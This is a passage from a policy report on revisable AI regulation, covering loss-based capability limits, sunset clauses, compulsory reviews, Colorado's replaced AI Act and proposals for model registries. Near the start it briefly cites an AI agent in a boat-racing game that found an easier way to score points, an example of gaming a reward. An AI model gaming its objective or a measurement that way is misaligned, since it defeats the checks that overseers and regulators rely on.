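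That would not make the limit useless, because halving the pace of development would give researchers twice as long to work on safety between one level of capability and the next. A more serious problem is that developers could manipulate the measure. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. It could still be as capable as any other model. A real developer would presumably try something subtler, as the AI agent in the boat-racing game did when it found an easier way to score points.

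Companies would also need a common test. They currently measure loss on different data and in different units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. OpenAI's test text comes from its own code, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the sharp fall in 2026 comes partly from how the company measured it. Ivanov's estimate hardly changed when he used web pages or other text instead of code, which is somewhat reassuring.

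Even with a common test, nobody knows which loss corresponds to which danger. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Any limit chosen now would therefore be partly arbitrary, much like the 10^26 limit. This arbitrariness would matter more if limits became binding. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki argued in September 2026 for making voluntary safety commitments mandatory, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them.

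Kaplan's preferred measures have problems too. *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the research group, explains that most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version of the index are internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Outsiders can't reproduce the scores Kaplan used to argue against a loss limit, and a company that writes its own benchmarks can influence its own results. A limit based on the public index would be easier to check, but developers could then train their models to do well on its benchmarks.

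The best thing about this dispute is that it came early. A rival company answered Pachocki's proposal with its own evidence in 12 days, before any law or compliance department depended on the proposal, whereas the 10^26 threshold entered an executive order without explanation. Both companies would be subject to the limits they are debating, so each has an interest in the measure that suits its own models. Google and other developers could help settle the dispute by publishing their own loss figures, as Mowshowitz has urged.

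## Tools for revisiting early rules, and how well they have worked

Nobody has adopted a limit on pretraining loss, so the proposal is still easy to change. A rule in a statute is much harder to change, so legislators sometimes write ways to revise it into the law. They can set an expiry date, require a review, let an agency update the details, or delay the start date until the agency is ready. Colorado tried several of these with its 2024 AI law, then replaced the law before it took effect.

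### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Dickinson and Frazier favor sunset clauses because these clauses make a rule's supporters show that it has worked, whereas normally its opponents have to show that it has failed.

An expiry date also gives more power to anyone who can block a vote. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators support a safety rule, but the chair of the committee responsible for it does not. The chair can do little about a permanent rule, because the 60 would vote down a repeal. But if the rule is about to expire, the chair can refuse to schedule a vote on renewing it until the supporters agree to weaken it.

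Something similar happened in Texas, where most state agencies close after about 12 years unless the legislature renews them. In 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state Senate, used the renewal of several agencies, including the one that licenses doctors, as leverage for unrelated bills on bathrooms and property taxes. The governor had to call a special session to keep the agencies open.

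Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states had followed by 1981. By 1990 about a dozen of the 36 had repealed their laws or stopped using them. Texas kept its system, gave it a permanent staff, and has abolished dozens of agencies. These laws mostly apply to agencies and licensing boards, so they are only indirect evidence about safety rules.

Federal surveillance powers are a closer comparison, because Congress put expiry dates on particular legal provisions. Sixteen powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It later extended the other two, along with a third power from 2004, six more times. Five of those extensions changed only the date. The other, in 2015, also ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. All three powers lapsed in March 2020, when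 Congress could not agree on a reform bill.

Sunset deadlines forced Congress to vote in 2010, 2011 and 2015, but only the 2015 vote came after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the phone program in 2013. Until then, members of Congress who knew about the program could not discuss it in public. A sunset clause makes legislators decide but doesn't provide them with evidence, so a temporary AI law would also need reporting duties.

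### Compulsory reviews

A legislature can instead require a review and leave the rule in force whatever the review finds. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on more than 1,300 reviews of regulations by nine agencies. Reviews required by law most often led to no change, while those that agencies chose to do led to action more often. This is probably partly because agencies choose to review rules they already think are faulty.

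Under a 2015 act, British ministers who make regulations affecting business must usually provide for a review within five years. The Regulatory Policy Committee, the government's own watchdog, has complained that departments fail to complete many of these reviews. A regulation stays in force even if its review is missed, so a busy department loses little by skipping the review.

American copyright law has banned people from breaking digital locks since 1998, and every three years the Librarian of Congress decides which uses to exempt. These reviews regularly change the rules because each one ends in a decision with legal force. But each exemption lasts only until the next review, so the process can also take away something people depend on. In 2012 the Librarian declined to renew an exemption that let people unlock new phones to change carriers. More than 100,000 people signed a petition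 to the White House, and Congress restored the exemption in 2014.

Dickinson and Frazier want the statute to specify who conducts the review, how the reviewer measures success, and which findings trigger a revision. California requires an annual reassessment of its frontier-model definition and specifies the reviewer and some criteria, but no finding obliges the Legislature to act.

### Powers to update a rule

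Agencies can usually change a regulation faster than legislators can pass a bill. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) therefore recommends that legislators let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition regularly.

They use SB 1047's fixed cost threshold of $100 million as a warning. Months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and later training, but even a total several times higher would have been far below the threshold.

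However, Winter and Bullock also think legislators probably added the cost test to reassure startups that the law would never reach them. The test could not have given that reassurance if an agency had the power to lower the threshold. Legislators may have had to accept the rigidity to get the bill through.

Agencies may also leave an updating power unused, as the European Commission has done with the AI Act's compute threshold, or use it and fail. In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted limits on workplace chemicals from a professional association's 1968 list. In 1989 it tried to tighten or add limits for 376 substances at once. A federal appeals court struck down the whole update in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit separately. Most of the 1971 limits stayed in force for decades, although OSHA calls many of them outdated.

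The association, meanwhile, revises its list every year. The International Organization for Standardization reviews each of its standards at least every five years and confirms, revises or withdraws it. These reviews keep standards current, but they do not update a law that cites an old edition. If a law adopted each new edition automatically, a private group could change people's legal duties without any public process. American agencies therefore generally adopt one edition at a time and have to repeat the work to adopt the next.

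### Waiting until the agency is ready

Dickinson and Frazier use the term "sunrise clause" for a provision that delays a law until certain conditions hold, such as an agency having the staff to enforce it. They argue that requiring safety documents from a developer produces "theater, not safety" if the agency cannot evaluate them.

When rules take effect only once a condition is met, companies cannot plan for them because the start date is unknown. EU governments raised this objection to a conditional start for the high-risk rules, and the Digital Omnibus set fixed dates instead. Opponents can also use the condition to block the law. For example, if duties begin only when an agency has hired ten qualified evaluators, a legislature can keep those duties from starting by funding fewer than ten positions.

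### How Colorado replaced its AI Act

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI. It aimed to prevent discrimination when companies use AI to make decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar opportunities. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" and said that industry leaders and others should use the time before it took effect to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Polis, the attorney general and Senator Robert Rodriguez, the bill's main sponsor, soon promised in a letter to revise it.

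The 2024 act also required a review. A task force reported before the 2025 legislative session, as IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* describes, but the legislature could not agree on amendments that spring, so the law stayed the same.

Polis put the law on the agenda of an August 2025 special session, which he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. After days of negotiation, legislators, consumer advocates and some technology companies reached a tentative deal, the Colorado Sun (2025) reports. According to Alamosa Citizen, it would have simplified the disclosures and let people correct information about themselves. The deal collapsed the next day, mainly over how far AI developers and the companies using their systems should be liable for discrimination. Rodriguez replaced his bill with a postponement of the law from February to June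 30, 2026.

On the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's recommendation, Polis then formed his own working group of business, labor, consumer and legal representatives, which published a draft in March 2026. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) calls the eventual bill, SB 26-189, virtually identical to that draft, with one exception. The Colorado General Assembly's record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that legislators introduced the bill on May 1 and finished work on it on May 12. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6.

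| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated tools that "materially influence" an important decision about a person |
| Preventing discrimination | Companies must take reasonable steps | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk assessments | Required regularly | Not required |
| Telling people | Detailed disclosures in advance | A short notice in advance, and an explanation within 30 days of an unfavorable decision |
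| Start date | February 2026, later June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Suppose an employer in Denver uses software to rank job applicants. Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to assess the risk that the software discriminated. Under the new act, it must tell applicants that it uses the software and explain the software's role to those it rejects. A rejected applicant can correct a wrong employment date and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The applicant cannot demand a correction of the score, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

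### Who pressed for the change

Rodriguez blamed spending by technology companies and the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block the 2024 act, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that requiring companies to prevent unintentional discriminatory effects violated the equal protection clause. In April the attorney general agreed not to enforce the act while a judge considered xAI's request to block it, and the resulting court order also covered any law that replaced the act.

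That agreement probably helped the bill pass, but it explains little of the bill's content, because the working group had published nearly the same text in March. The industry's influence is easier to see in the earlier negotiations, when technology companies refused the August deal and then got a law with fewer duties.

Yet the final bill also had support from groups that had wanted strong rules, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and a disability rights coalition. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), 12 witnesses at the May 5 Senate committee hearing supported the bill, 10 asked for amendments, one was neutral and none opposed it. Those asking for amendments included the Chamber of Commerce as well as consumer and labor groups, such as Consumer Reports and a communications workers' union.

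In The Colorado Sun (2026), Rodriguez said "everybody lost and everybody won". Representative Javier Mabrey voted for the bill because he thought some regulation was better than none, but said the bill did "nowhere near enough" to protect people.

### Was it easier because the law had not started?

In one respect, the 2024 act was clearly easier to change early than it would have been after five years, when both applicants and companies would have resisted more. No rejected applicant had yet used the act to challenge a decision, so legislators were not taking away a protection that anyone had relied on. Some companies had presumably begun to prepare, but none had spent years running its hiring or lending under the act.

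The revision still took two years and several failed attempts. Because the 2024 act had not taken effect, companies that opposed it had no duties under it during negotiations. A failed deal followed by a postponement therefore suited them, while consumer advocates gained nothing from waiting. If the law had been in force, its duties would have applied even if negotiations failed, and companies would have had more reason to compromise.

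Replacing the act early also left legislators without evidence of whether risk assessments reduced discrimination or how much they cost. They relied on competing forecasts, much as they had in 2024. The change may have been sensible, but Colorado learned almost nothing from its first law about the effects of such a law.

The new act has its own provisions for revision. The attorney general may further define "materially influence", the phrase that determines which tools the act covers. Until 2030, he must also give companies 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, if he thinks a correction is possible and the violation was not knowing or repeated. The working group's draft had allowed up to 90 days, which Rodriguez compared to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Here the sunset clause applies to a concession to business, so enforcement will become stricter unless companies persuade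 the legislature to renew the correction period.

The start date is less well designed. The attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to adopt rules on what companies must tell people after an unfavorable decision, but the duties begin the same day. His October draft kept that date and promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the promise is not binding and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. The request seems reasonable, since companies cannot follow rules they have not seen, but granting it would be the third postponement since 2024. As of November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the act to start on January 1.

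### The case for courts and temporary laws

Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will use these tools well. They argue that voters reward visible action and that a legislator who revises a law may seem to be backtracking. They would therefore leave most AI harms to judge-made law and use narrow, temporary statutes for risks it cannot handle.

The best argument for relying on courts is that they learn from actual cases. Judges can ask whether a company took reasonable care with a chatbot in 2026, and ask the same about whatever replaces it in 2036. Lawsuits also uncover facts about failures that no legislator could have predicted. And a person suing for compensation has to show a real loss, while legislators can pass a bill because they fear a harm that hasn't happened.

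The court record is less encouraging. The Supreme Court has repeated its rule on corporate rights for more than a century without fully explaining it. The *Garcia* case settled before trial or appeal, so it produced little of the information Dickinson and Frazier expect from litigation. Courts also generally act after someone has been hurt, a serious drawback if the harm is a pandemic. Dickinson and Frazier accept that some new systemic risks may need statutes, so the disagreement is partly about how many AI risks are of that kind.

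Colorado is also a partial counterexample to their pessimism about legislatures. Its legislators openly reversed a law they had passed two years earlier, and few voted against the reversal. They were willing to revisit the first law but lacked evidence about how it worked.

### Building the capacity to regulate later

Winter and Bullock also want governments to avoid heavy rules for now, but they think waiting is useful only if governments use the time to prepare. They assume that within ten years AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, that nobody knows what form this change will take, and that governments will need years to build the expertise to respond. They recommend collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, testing models and hiring experts. They also favor rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing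 a particular dangerous ability.

These measures require little work from companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. None of the AI companies the rule covered objected to the basic idea.

Winter and Bullock call the approach "radical" because they would spend almost unlimited public money on it. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost many times over. But the same reasoning supports any measure with a small chance of helping, so it gives governments no way to choose between them. Governments also have limited political attention and, as Winter and Bullock acknowledge, struggle to hire people who can earn far more in industry.

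Information and expertise would have helped in several of the cases above. Congress reformed the phone-records program once it could debate the facts in public, while Colorado had no facts to debate. But the capacity to revisit a rule does not guarantee action. The European Commission, for example, has not used its power to change its compute threshold. Capacity can also disappear quickly, as happened with the 2024 reporting rule when President Trump revoked the order behind it.

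A common objection is that a government with more power to regulate will use it too soon or abuse it. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list because of this concern. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies.

They apply the same reasoning to federal preemption. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a federal ban on state AI rules would be hard to reverse and might not be followed by any federal rules. They recommend that Congress first decide on a federal approach and then override only the state laws that conflict with it. This seems right whatever one thinks of the state laws, because a state can revise its own law, whereas a ban could leave a gap that only Congress can fill.

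### Institutions that produce rules

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that governments pay too much attention to the content of AI rules and too little to the institutions that produce them. She proposes a national registry for frontier models. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained a model, how they tested it and what risks they knew of. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could stop its sale quickly by suspending the registration. She also proposes a similar registry for AI agents, so that someone harmed by one could find out whom to sue.

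When Hadfield and two colleagues first suggested a model registry in July 2023, they set the initial threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose it to mark the limit of the government's knowledge, and did not claim that danger began there. An error in a registration threshold does less harm than an error in a threshold for safety duties, because registration only requires disclosure. The registration threshold still has to change as models change, and a very efficient model could fall below it.

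Her more ambitious proposal is a market in regulation. The government would set a required result, such as keeping a measure of bias in hiring software below a certain level, and license several private regulators to work out how to achieve it. Each developer would choose one regulator and follow its requirements. A regulator whose clients missed the target would risk losing its license. The private regulators could change their technical rules as often as necessary without waiting for a legislature.

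This deals directly with the problem of outdated tests, but it works only if the government can measure results. Bias in hiring can be measured, though experts disagree about the right measure. It is much harder to establish whether a model has made a biological attack more likely, and the regulators' own tests might be the main evidence.

Competition could also favor lenient regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield replies that a private regulator can lose its whole business for failing the public, whereas a captured public agency usually survives. That threat works only if the government can realistically carry it out. She notes that a 1938 American law allowed for one or more private regulators of securities brokers, but a single organization now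 has a monopoly. If AI regulation also ended up with a single licensed regulator, the government could hardly suspend it, and the institution meant to keep rules current would be hard to replace.

### The case for durable rules

Making a safety rule easier to revise also makes it easier to weaken. Companies affected by a rule will send lawyers and lobbyists to every review, while the people it protects are numerous, unorganized and often unaware that it exists. Each expiry date or scheduled review gives the companies another chance to weaken the rule. Several changes described so far fit this pattern. Colorado dropped its risk assessments, the EU postponed its high-risk duties, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

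Reviews are also poorly suited to judging rules meant to prevent rare disasters. Suppose that without a certain rule, a disaster would have a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The chance of five years passing without one would be about 90 percent (0.98^5). Reviewers looking back after five years would therefore probably find no disasters whether or not the rule worked, but they would find plenty of evidence of the burdens it had imposed. Legislators who let a rule expire unless its supporters could prove its benefits might discard a good one.

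This is a strong objection to sunset clauses for rules on catastrophic risk, but a weaker argument against revision in general, because durable rules also preserve mistakes. California's flame test lasted 38 years, and OSHA's old chemical limits left workers with less protection than newer evidence supported. Revisions can also strengthen rules, as when Illinois added an audit to the framework it had copied from California. Passing a statute does not guarantee durability either, since Colorado's 2024 act never came into force.

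Legislators can make some parts of a law easier to change than others. They could keep the basic duty permanent and let an agency update the numbers and tests, but require stronger evidence to loosen a requirement than to tighten it. The EU's rules for changing its list of high-risk AI uses already partly follow this approach.
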